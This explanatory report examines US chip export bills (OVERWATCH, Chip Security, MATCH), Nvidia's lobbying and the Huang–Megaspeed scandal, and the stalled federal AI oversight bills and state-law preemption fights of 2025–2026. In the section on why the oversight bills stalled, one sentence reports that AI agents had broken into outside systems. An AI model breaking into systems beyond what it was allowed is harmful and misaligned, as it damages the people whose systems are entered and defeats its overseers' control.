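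OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH could still be dropped. GAIN AI had also entered the Senate's text, but it failed in the private negotiations. As of mid-July, the administration had not publicly stated its position on any of the three bills. Events between July and December therefore matter more to whether the bills survive than to how they entered the text.

### What did the licensing records show?

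On 19 November 2026 Mast released the records of the nearly 880,000 chips that the Commerce Department had licensed for Chinese buyers by 11 May. Lau and colleagues reported that 75,000 of them were for Alibaba, which together with Tencent's 150,000 made up about a quarter of the total. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, Tencent's 150,000 chips could complete a 10^26-operation training run in about 19 days. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, according to Townhall. The licences covered about one and a half times that number, and the H200 is more powerful than most of Huawei's products. The licences also covered more than 30 times as many chips as the minimum estimate for the smuggling networks.

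A New York Times investigation published on 7 November found that the Commerce Department had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy H200s or assemble them into servers. Some had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military. The January rule was supposed to keep the chips from military users, so supporters of OVERWATCH could argue that Congress needed to see buyers' names before BIS issued a licence.

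None of the approved chips had shipped by 11 May, so the records are less damaging than they look from the headline figure. They still show what officials were prepared to allow, which is the right evidence for a bill about official discretion.

The approvals came before July, but the records were published later. Unless members had seen the figures privately, the records cannot have influenced the decision to put OVERWATCH in the Senate package and could only have strengthened support for keeping it there. Mast was already pressing for the bill by 19 November and had an obvious interest in releasing the records then.

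### Megaspeed and Nvidia's chief executive

Well before the scandal, Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. According to the New York Times, Commerce Department agents had spent months investigating it for suspected smuggling when Nvidia's legal team contacted them, and the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

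On 29 October 2026 the Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. On 8 November Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged an affair with her. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, called the espionage allegations unfounded and said they were intended to smear Beijing, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

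Huang resigned on 12 November. Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed Nvidia's directors to take him back, and the directors did so on 23 November. The same day, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List, a blacklist that restricts access to American technology.

Sponsors of the three bills immediately used the affair to press for their legislation. On 9 November Banks and Warren cited it in a joint appeal for OVERWATCH, and Pete Ricketts cited Nvidia's relationship with Megaspeed in calling for the MATCH Act. House Democrats opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family had influenced his decisions. Five Democratic senators, including Warren, said Americans deserved to know why the president had intervened on Huang's behalf.

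The allegations support some of the bills much better than others. If Megaspeed did divert chips from Southeast Asia, audits under the Chip Security Act might have found them missing. Limits on remote access would matter if Chinese customers had used chips that stayed in Megaspeed's data centres. MATCH concerns machines for making chips in China, and the allegations are irrelevant to whether ASML should service a Chinese factory's scanners.

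The scandal probably helped mainly by making it embarrassing to take Nvidia's side. That could have been decisive in private talks, where GAIN AI was dropped a year earlier. The scandal also drew attention to enforcement. A law limiting where chips may go accomplishes little if an investigation stalls, and the three bills would leave most enforcement to the department that members were accusing of mishandling this investigation.

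### The election and the White House

Democrats won control of both chambers on 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. The poll is weak evidence of demand for chip controls, because voters worried about electricity prices or jobs could have given the same answer.

The new members will not take office until January, so the election changed no votes in December. But with Warren in line to lead Senate Banking and Jeffries due to become Speaker, opponents of the three bills could expect stricter ones within months if these failed. That gave the administration and Nvidia's remaining allies a reason to accept texts that had already been through a Republican Congress, although none of them has publicly said so.

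On 9 November, six days after the election, Mast revealed that the White House had added provisions to OVERWATCH on Chinese companies' access to American chips in overseas data centres. The Korea Times, citing Punchbowl News, reported that officials had also given technical comments on MATCH. Trump himself had not endorsed any of the three bills.

Drafting help falls short of support, but it is a clear change from the administration's behaviour in 2025, because an administration that wants to kill a provision has little reason to improve it. The White House also had a policy interest in this text. The Commerce Department issued its remote-access rule on 16 November at the direction of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, according to Eastland, and OVERWATCH could give at least part of that policy a firmer legal basis.

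Some observers saw a bargain over Huang. Brendan Steinhauser of The Alliance for Secure AI told Marketplace that Trump was getting Huang back at Nvidia in exchange for giving lawmakers more control over the technology. Such a bargain is unlikely to explain the White House's change of approach, because Mast disclosed the new provisions three days before Huang resigned and two weeks before he returned. The officials must have started drafting even earlier, perhaps before the Times published its first report on the affair. A bargain could still explain why the White House made no effective attempt to remove the bills later in November.

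### The clearance of 3 December

After the election, the hardest dispute for negotiators on the defence bill was the size of the defence budget, followed by how Congress should respond to the prospect of renewed military action against Iran, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The administration wanted $1.1 trillion through ordinary appropriations and another $350 billion through the budget procedure that avoids the 60-vote requirement. Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat on Senate Armed Services, expected the defence bill and the defence spending bill to be settled together, Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported. If the budget talks had failed, the chip provisions could therefore have failed too, however popular they were.

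Lawmakers meanwhile circulated revised versions of the export bills. Some of the language came from the BLADE Act, which is not among the three bills that Eastland says leaders cleared. Speaker Mike Johnson's support for adding chip restrictions was especially useful because Republicans still controlled the House and he could have kept the provisions out.

After House and Senate leaders approved the three bills, the sponsors needed only Scott's permission. He gave it on 3 December, shortly before he opened a televised Senate Banking hearing at which senators questioned Huang about Nvidia's compliance with export controls. Eastland attributes this account to people familiar with the private negotiations.

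Scott consented instead of holding a markup, so most members of his committee had no formal opportunity to amend the bills. He has not publicly explained his decision. Refusing would have meant defending Nvidia's position on national television and, most likely, leaving the subject to Warren a month later.

The same sources told Eastland that the bills had changed very little. The main changes she reports are that OVERWATCH gained its provisions on remote access, while MATCH became easier on toolmakers that service machines in China. Having so few changes is an unusually good result for the sponsors, because administrations typically ask for their last changes at this point in the negotiations.

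At the hearing, Huang said that the highest-end chips should go to American companies. Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million the year before lobbying against his bill, GAIN AI, which would have required something similar. Huang said he did not know the bill's details.

### A warning from 1998

Some opponents object to putting the chip measures in the defence bill, as well as to the measures themselves. Writing in Townhall in November 2026, a former congressman recalled voting for a defence bill in 1998 that moved commercial communications satellites onto the list of controlled munitions. Congress was reacting to reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites that contained no American parts, and he argued that American industry suffered. He wanted Congress to pass a "clean" defence bill without the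 three chip measures.

Congress did not let the president ease the satellite controls until the fiscal 2013 defence bill, about 14 years later. The episode is a reason for caution about legislating in response to a scandal, because a restriction can enter the defence bill in a few months and then be hard to remove. The parallel is closest for MATCH, because foreign toolmakers facing American controls would have a similar reason to replace American components.

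The comparison is weaker for OVERWATCH, which would let BIS change its technical limits after about 18 months without going back to Congress. Satellite buyers could also turn to established European manufacturers, while Chinese buyers of AI chips depend on domestic factories that struggle to make enough chips. As for haste, House Foreign Affairs had approved all three bills at least seven months before Scott cleared them. The remote-access provisions are newer, and members have had much less time to examine them.

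### What still has to happen?

As of 4 December 2026, the negotiators had not published the final text and neither chamber had voted on it. Eastland reported that the package could appear within days. Until then, the exact duties in all three bills remain uncertain.

Once the bill's text is released, anyone who wants to remove the chip provisions will have to renegotiate a deal that covers the whole defence budget. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Marketplace that Trump would have to accept almost anything in the bill because he wants more defence spending and continued funding for the Iran war.

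This is probably right, though "have to" is too strong. Trump vetoed the fiscal 2021 defence bill in December 2020 for reasons largely unrelated to defence spending, and Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021. Presidents had vetoed five earlier defence bills since the late 1970s, and each time Congress still enacted a bill for that year.

Congress may not have time to override a veto this year. A bill dies if Congress adjourns for good during the ten days the president has to act on it and he has not signed it. Congress cannot override this "pocket veto". The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the defence bill would have to reach Trump by about 22 December to rule one out. In 2025 the Senate gave its final approval on 17 December. The same date this year would leave less than a week to spare.

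## How have Nvidia and the chip industry lobbied against the export bills?

Nvidia raised its spending on federal lobbying from $90,000 in 2022 to nearly $5 million in 2025, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the company's case directly to President Trump. In December 2025, negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act from the defence bill. Nvidia spent about a third more on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, but congressional leaders still cleared three export bills. The White House had opposed GAIN AI but helped draft part of the 2026 package, so both results fit its position better than they fit Nvidia's spending.

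### The money

Companies that lobby the federal government must report every quarter how much they spent, which bills they lobbied on, and which agencies they lobbied. They don't have to say whether they supported or opposed a bill, or how much they spent on each one.

CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* gives Nvidia's lobbying totals for 2022 and 2025. The company spent $640,000 in 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Legis1, a site that tracks lobbying, puts Nvidia's total spending from 2015 to 2024 at $1.85 million, so the 2023 total was probably no more than about $1.2 million.

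Nvidia (2026) reported spending $1.29 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. It spent $1.25 million in the second, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), and a record $2.15 million in the third. The three-quarter total was $4.69 million, up from $3.46 million in the same months of 2025.

| Period | Nvidia's lobbying | Export bills at the time |
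|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Probably at most $1.2 million | None of the main bills introduced yet |
| 2024 | $640,000 | House passes the first remote-access bill |
| January–June 2025 | $1.56 million | Chip Security Act introduced |
| July–September 2025 | $1.9 million | Banks promotes GAIN AI for the defence bill |
| October–December 2025 | $1.46 million | Senate passes GAIN AI, negotiators drop it |
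| January–June 2026 | $2.54 million | House Foreign Affairs approves OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH |
| July–September 2026 | $2.15 million | All three join the Senate's defence package |

Infobae also gives higher totals of $6 million for 2025 and $6.04 million for the first nine months of 2026. These totals probably add in the fees that outside lobbying firms report separately, which would count some money twice.

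These sums are small for a large technology company. Meta spent nearly $6 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Nvidia (2025) reported revenue of $57.0 billion for the three months to October 2025. At that rate, the company earns enough revenue to cover a year of its lobbying in about 11 minutes.

The reports also leave out some of the most useful contacts with officials, because Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying. That definition includes campaigns aimed at the public but covers fewer executive-branch officials than the lobbying law does, so calls to Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, may not count as lobbying.

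The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose board includes Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, spent $1.8 million on lobbying in 2025, which CBS News calls the largest outlay in the group's history. CBS also describes a campaign costing nearly $10.5 million that Teter helped to run. That figure must cover a longer period or other organisations, because Nvidia and the SIA together spent less than $7 million in 2025.

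### Did Nvidia spend $5 million against GAIN AI?

Huang told the Senate Banking hearing on 3 December 2026 that American companies should get the best chips. Senator Jim Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million and "hired dozens of lobbyists" to defeat GAIN AI, Eastland reported. Banks also reminded Huang that he had called the bill "detrimental" to the United States. Huang had made that remark to reporters at the Capitol a year earlier, but he said he did not recall it and did not know the bill's details.

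Both of Banks's numbers are roughly right for all of Nvidia's lobbying in 2025, but not for its lobbying on his bill, GAIN AI. The fight over the bill took place mainly in the second half of the year, when Nvidia spent about $3.4 million lobbying on all subjects. Its report for the last quarter, as quoted by Quiver Quantitative, also lists the defence bill, the Chip Security Act, and energy, competition and workforce policy. Nvidia therefore probably spent well under $3.4 million on GAIN AI alone.

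CBS News counted 34 Nvidia lobbyists in 2025, up from four in 2022. Nvidia's own filing for early 2026 lists only five, so most of the 34 probably worked for outside firms. According to Senate filings, two such firms took on Nvidia as a client in August 2025, which was shortly before senators took up the defence bill.

Huang's answer is harder to accept than Banks's arithmetic, because he had publicly criticised the GAIN AI Act and Nvidia had spent months working against it. But he could consistently believe that Americans should get the best chips and still oppose the bill. Nvidia said in September 2025 that it never deprived American customers in order to serve others, which, if true, would make the bill unnecessary.

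### Access to the president and the Commerce Department

On 3 December 2025 Huang met Trump and then met privately with Republican senators. Fortune (2025) reported that a few senators called the meeting productive and that Mike Rounds described it as "a very healthy discussion". Four days later the negotiators published a defence bill without GAIN AI.

Bloomberg had reported in November that White House officials were already urging members to reject the measure, so Huang's 3 December meeting may not have been decisive, despite its timing. It could have strengthened the officials' existing opposition. Huang had also been talking to the president for months.

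Trump later appointed Huang to his council of science and technology advisers. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, points out that Huang can press his views on AI policy there in person. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, complained in a statement on the committee's website that Huang had made time for a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago and a private dinner with Senate Republicans, but not for a public hearing.

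Nvidia also reportedly gave $25 million towards the new White House ballroom, about five times its lobbying budget for 2025. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says the gift came months before Trump approved H200 sales to China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. The timing does not prove a bargain, but the gift helps show how little of Nvidia's effort to win favour appears in its lobbying reports.

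Teter handled much of the contact with the Commerce Department. At times he called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kessler several times a day, two people familiar with the calls told CBS News. A former department official said the agency had come to put Nvidia's success ahead of national security. Nvidia's spokesperson said Teter engages in "respectful back-and-forth". The critics spoke anonymously, and some may have lost arguments with Teter, but Nvidia did not dispute in its response how often he called.

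These calls could achieve more than a visit to Congress, because BIS can open the Chinese market by changing its review policy, as it did for the H200. Nvidia only needed Congress not to restrict that power.

### Trade groups, staff and commentators

Nvidia's five in-house lobbyists include a former legislative director for Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee until January 2025, and a former aide to the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. Nvidia's lobbying filing for early 2026 lists the OVERWATCH, Chip Security and Remote Access Security bills, and includes the National Security Council and the Treasury among the offices the company contacted.

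In August 2026 Nvidia set up a political action committee, which collects up to $5,000 a year from each eligible employee and gives it to candidates. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Washington Influence With New PAC As AI Regulations Loom* reports that the company also hired Bruce Andrews, a former Commerce Department official who had run government affairs at Intel. Both steps came after the three bills became part of the Senate's package.

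Campaign donations from the chip industry seem to have had little influence on these bills. The Semiconductor Industry Association's political committee gave Representative Gregory Meeks $2,500, and he later proposed a complete ban on H200 sales to China.

The SIA made Nvidia's position appear more widely supported. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told CBS News that the association had been "very opposed" to bills tightening chip controls. A former SIA official told CBS that Nvidia struck even conciliatory lines acknowledging the government's security concerns. This claim rests on one anonymous source, and the SIA did not comment. If it is true, the association's statements are weak evidence of what other chipmakers think.

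Toolmakers have more divided interests. Applied Materials and other American companies have long complained that controls on them alone shift Chinese sales to Dutch and Japanese competitors. The MATCH Act would put those competitors under similar rules. SEMI, the main association for equipment makers, represents both the American companies and their foreign competitors, so it would find it harder than the SIA to campaign for a single position.

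Nvidia also had allies on social media in January 2026, when Laura Loomer and White House adviser David Sacks attacked OVERWATCH. Roll Call reported that Sacks endorsed a post blaming the bill on "Never Trumpers and Obama/Biden former staffers". Bill Huizenga, who sponsored the Chip Security Act, told the committee that people were "literally being paid" to hold these opinions.

Lobbying reports do not itemise payments to commentators, so nobody can use them to check Huizenga's allegation. Loomer and Sacks also had their own political reasons for defending the president's control over exports. The campaign, whoever organised it, had little effect on the committee, which approved OVERWATCH 42–2.

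### Who wanted the bills?

Some of Nvidia's biggest customers supported GAIN AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft had publicly endorsed the bill and that officials in Amazon's cloud business had privately told Senate staff they backed it. Anthropic also supported it. Google and Meta had not taken a position.

These companies had a commercial reason to support the bill, because it would have given them priority over Chinese buyers for scarce chips. This priority was probably the main attraction for Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic also has competitors in China, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for strict chip controls on security grounds since at least January 2025.

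OVERWATCH offers cloud companies a licence exemption for "trusted" American companies instead of a right to buy chips first. Anthropic listed the bill in its lobbying report for the third quarter of 2026, when it spent $2.11 million on all subjects, almost as much as Nvidia. The two companies were on opposite sides on chip exports, at least. Their accounting methods differ, but their similar totals undermine a complaint by Brendan Steinhauser of The Alliance for Secure AI, who told Infobae that all the money was on the side of no regulation.

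In Congress, the bills drew support from Republicans who see China as the main threat and Democrats who distrust Trump's dealings with Nvidia. Advocacy groups such as FDD Action also backed them on security grounds. These supporters could back the bills without agreeing on domestic AI regulation. At the December hearing, Warren said she wanted to rein in AI development but had not met "a single American" who wanted China's military to use American AI (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chair, said senators were "of one mind" on national security.

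### The case against the bills

Former Kansas congressman Todd Tiahrt argued in Townhall in November 2026 that foreign sales pay for American research and keep specialised suppliers in business. The nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips that the Commerce Department had licensed for Chinese buyers would sell for about $26 billion at an assumed $30,000 each, before the government's 25% share.

Nvidia hardly needs that money for research. In the quarter to October 2025, its operating expenses, which include research, were $5.8 billion, and its net profit was $31.9 billion. It returned $37.0 billion to shareholders over nine months. Nvidia has also told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it took in $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the quarter to October 2026. That is about 4% of its total revenue in the same quarter a year earlier, and its total sales have grown since.

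The argument is stronger for toolmakers. Eastland reported that ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. A company that lost a fifth of its sales might well have to cut research or raise prices for factories elsewhere.

Huang's main argument is that the US would lose market share by leaving China. He told senators that leaving would "immediately concede 40-50-60% of the world" to Chinese companies and that America would never win it back (Alabama Public Radio, *Alabama Senator Britt takes part in pointed questioning of Jensen Huang*, 2026). The range is too wide to be an estimate, but his concern is plausible. Programmers write AI software for a particular company's chips. If Chinese developers have to write for Huawei's chips, their models will run best on them, and customers in other countries who want those models will have a reason to buy Huawei's chips too. Huawei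 would also have a large home market where it could improve its products without competition from Nvidia.

By Tiahrt's figures, Huawei's shipments of AI accelerators in China grew from more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025 to 572,000 in the first half of 2026. American law is only part of the reason for this growth. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Even if Congress rejected all three bills, Beijing might still reserve much of the market for Huawei.

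Tiahrt also cites as a warning the satellite export rules of 1998, which led foreign manufacturers to avoid American parts. In 2007 a Chinese rocket launched one of the satellites built without those parts, Chinasat 6B, for a Chinese operator. The Defense and State Departments later concluded that the rules were damaging American industry and security.

Much of the damage from the satellite rules came from lost sales to friendly countries, because even allied buyers needed munitions licences. OVERWATCH mainly restricts sales to China and other countries of concern. The Chip Security Act is closer to the satellite rules because it would apply to chips exported anywhere. Under that act, a German cloud company might have to accept audits that a Chinese supplier would not require, though it would not need a munitions licence.

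### Scarce chips, Chinese factories and the military

Supporters of the bills quote Huang to answer the argument about lost sales. In November 2025 he said that Nvidia's data-centre processors were "sold out" at cloud companies, and in August 2026 he said the construction of AI infrastructure was "at full steam". If Nvidia can sell every advanced chip it makes, a ban on sales to China costs it little revenue, and a sale to China leaves fewer chips for everyone else. This argument would be weaker if supply caught up with demand, and it is already weaker for older products such as the H200 than for the newest ones, although older and newer chips compete for memory and some manufacturing capacity.

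China's production limits make it hard for Huawei to replace Nvidia quickly. Suppose that all 572,000 of its accelerators were the Ascend 910C, one of its stronger chips, which performs about 800 trillion operations a second at 16 bits:

572,000 × 800 ÷ 2,250 ≈ 203,000 Nvidia B200s

Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2025 was $51.2 billion, equivalent to roughly a million B200s at an assumed $40,000 each, after allowing for networking equipment. Huawei's computing output in early 2026 was therefore about a tenth of what Nvidia was already selling. On that estimate, Huawei is far from able to supply the rest of the world, and the licensed American chips would have added substantially to China's supply.

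But forecasts of China's limits have been wrong before. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. By Tiahrt's figures, Huawei shipped more than that in the first six months, though some of those chips may have contained parts made earlier in Taiwan. The limits also depend on whether Chinese factories can get foreign tools, so supporters of chip controls also wanted the MATCH Act.

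Huang argued in July 2025 that China's armed forces would avoid American chips because Washington could cut off the supply. They might avoid them in weapons, but a general or a contractor could still use a commercial data centre for planning, code-breaking or design work, and stop if the supply ended. A former Commerce official told CBS News that a handful of organisations "clearly linked to the Chinese military" were receiving Nvidia's chips.

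Huang weakened his own case at the December hearing. He acknowledged to senators that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips to China, and said the complexity of the supply chain made it "difficult", if not "impossible", to tell exactly where the company's chips end up. He was explaining smuggling, and licensed sales at least go to a known first buyer. But the January 2026 rule relies on Chinese buyers to screen their own customers, and by Huang's account it is hard for a seller to know who those customers are.

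### What did the lobbying achieve?

In Congress alone, Nvidia's lobbying record is poor. It spent $1.9 million on lobbying in the quarter before the Senate passed its bill with the GAIN AI provision still in it. Committee members then backed OVERWATCH almost unanimously despite public opposition from Nvidia's allies. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two companies were pressing the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the new defence bill. Those provisions survived Nvidia's most expensive quarter of lobbying.

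GAIN AI failed when the White House joined the effort against it. On OVERWATCH, the administration was divided from the start. Roll Call reported that in January, while Sacks was attacking the bill, Mast said his amended text drew partly on "technical assistance" from the administration. By November the White House was adding its own provisions to the bill. This suggests Nvidia's lobbying could reinforce the position of a president who already agreed with the company, but could not defeat a measure that Congress wanted and the White House was willing to accept.

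Two defence bills are a small sample for judging Nvidia's influence, and the company might have won more in the second set of negotiations if the scandal over Huang's affair had not broken just as they were ending. Successful lobbying can also be invisible. Senate Banking never held a markup on any of the main export bills, and the 2026 package left out GAIN AI, the SAFE Chips Act and Meeks's ban on H200 sales, all of which would have hurt Nvidia more in the short term. Nvidia's lobbying may have contributed to these outcomes, or the sponsors may have known that Trump would not accept a direct reversal of his H200 policy.

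The industry did get changes to the bills. The sponsors of MATCH dropped its outright ban on servicing restricted machines in China, and Chip Security now allows audits and attestations as well as location checks. These changes address the industry's objections, but supporters who wanted a workable law also had reasons to make them.

OVERWATCH gained a ban on Blackwell sales to China in January, but its sponsors later cut the ban's minimum length to 18 months. That would keep Blackwell chips out of China until at least mid-2028. Nvidia is already selling their successor, Vera Rubin, so by then Blackwell will be an older product, much as the H200 was when Trump approved its sale. The executive branch, where Nvidia's lobbying has worked best, would then again decide whether to license Blackwell sales.

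## Why have the domestic oversight bills stalled?

The oversight bills have stalled mainly because President Trump and the Republicans who control the congressional agenda have preferred voluntary commitments to legal duties. Members who wanted a bill also disagreed over state laws. Leading Republicans would accept federal duties for AI developers only if Congress overrode state AI laws, and leading Democrats would give up those laws only in return for strong federal protections.

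Both problems became acute in September 2026. AI agents had broken into outside systems, the heads of several large AI companies were asking for a slower pace, and members of Congress had bipartisan bills ready, but none passed.

### Attempts to override state laws

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the president's tax and spending bill. They were using a budget procedure that avoids the Senate's 60-vote requirement but is limited to provisions that affect the budget. A ban on state laws has no obvious effect on the budget, so Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium as a condition of federal broadband money.

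Many state Republicans objected. Inside Privacy lists 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, called the provision "federal overreach" and said it would stop her state from enforcing its new law against AI-generated child pornography, according to The Texas Tribune (2025).

Cruz then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. The moratorium would last five years and exempt laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names and likenesses. But Axios (2025) reported that even exempt laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Companies could have used that phrase to challenge the laws Blackburn wanted to protect. She soon abandoned the deal, saying that Congress should pass its own protections before it stopped states from making theirs,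 according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it, according to Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025). The margin was larger than the actual opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed. But the opponents still had the few Republican votes they needed to win.

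The White House tried again that autumn to pass preemption, this time through the defence bill. Cruz told Fox News that discussions were continuing but "it is the White House that is driving". John Thune, the Senate majority leader, wanted a version that preserved states' rights, according to the Washington Examiner's *Thune casts doubt on AI moratorium pushed by White House*. In December, negotiators left both preemption and the GAIN AI Act out of the final text. The White House got the result it wanted on GAIN AI, which it had opposed, but its support was not enough to get preemption included.

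Trump responded with an executive order on 11 December 2025. In it, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed Congress.

In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a national AI law. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said he hoped Congress would send the president a bill that year, but Republicans were already disagreeing over children's safety (Axios, *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift*, 2026). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Senate Commerce, said she was committed to a federal standard if it gave people "genuine assurance that AI is safe to use" (AI & Tech Brief, *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework*, 2026).

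By June the White House was negotiating with Blackburn. It would support age verification and two bills she had long promoted, the Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act on unauthorised digital replicas, in exchange for some preemption of state laws. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that White House officials disagreed among themselves about how many state laws to override, and that child-safety groups disliked overriding any. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported that Trump met Cruz and Blackburn in July but did not endorse a deal. The House had meanwhile advanced its own child-safety package, which lacked the duty of care that senators wanted to place on online platforms.

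| Proposal | What states would lose | What Congress would enact in return | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, May–July 2025 | Enforcement of most AI laws for ten years, later five | No federal duties | The Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Defence bill, late 2025 | Terms never settled | No agreed federal standard | Negotiators left it out |
| White House–Blackburn talks, mid-2026 | Some AI laws | Protections for children and for people's likenesses | Trump did not endorse a deal |
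| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on model development, for three years | Published safety plans and licensed audits | The sponsors split the draft into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Laws on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Similar federal duties and an emergency power | No committee vote; one sponsor is revising it |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | A duty of care and a power to block unsafe models | The negotiators did not agree |

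The 2025 proposals offered little or nothing in exchange for preemption. By 2026, supporters of preemption had evidently learned that they could not get it without concessions, and their proposals included substantial federal duties.

### What the states already require

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety plan and follow it. All covered developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

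New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires them to get permission before releasing a model. Illinois has also passed a frontier-safety law.

The Trump administration has opposed such laws even in Republican states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed a bill that would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it did not become law.

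The Utah letter is good evidence of what the White House objects to. The bill required published plans and incident reports, but it did not require a licence, make models pass a test or create a power to stop a release. An administration that would not accept these requirements from a state was unlikely to welcome them from Congress, unless the federal law also gave it something it wanted more.

### Why the two sides could not agree

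Companies already have to comply with California's law, so a federal law with similar duties would cost them little extra. Preemption would protect them from stricter laws that other states may pass later. Supporters of oversight would lose the chance to pass such laws, and Congress might not update the federal law for many years.

In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act draft. They warned that technology companies would use the freeze in court to challenge other state protections. Fiefia, who signed the letter, said at a December debate that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave child safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states.

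Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued at the same debate that companies needed one national standard. He cited state laws that require websites to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information needed to do so. He also feared that some small services would leave states where compliance was too difficult. These burdens are real, but his example comes from online safety, and California and New York have so far imposed broadly similar duties on frontier developers.

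Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, suggested that Congress copy the strongest state protections into federal law. Courts could then set aside only those state rules that directly conflicted with the federal law. Representative Lori Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act similarly lets stricter state laws stand. This approach would satisfy many Democrats, but companies and Republicans would lose most of their reason to accept the bill, since states could still add duties at any time.

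This disagreement is especially damaging in the Senate, where Republicans hold 53 seats in the present Congress and voting rules mean a contested bill needs at least seven votes from the other side. A bill that overrode state laws and asked little of developers would struggle to get those votes. If a bill left state laws alone, its sponsors would have to win over Cruz, who said in Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) that federal standards "must also address the burgeoning patchwork of state laws".

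### The Senate talks of 2026

Cruz, Thune and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar came close to proposing a bill in July. Newsquawk, a financial news service, relayed a report by the political newsletter Punchbowl that objections from Anthropic put their agreement on hold. Anthropic wanted developers to disclose risks publicly and opposed letting the Commerce Department seek injunctions. The account is second-hand and relies on unnamed sources, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic stopped the bill. But it is consistent with the later disagreements, which were also about how much power the government should have.

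Events in early September made the bill look more urgent. A researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning publicly that AI could wipe out humanity, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk also asked for more caution. On 10 September, Gold reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reports that a day later the negotiators were arguing again about how far the bill should go.

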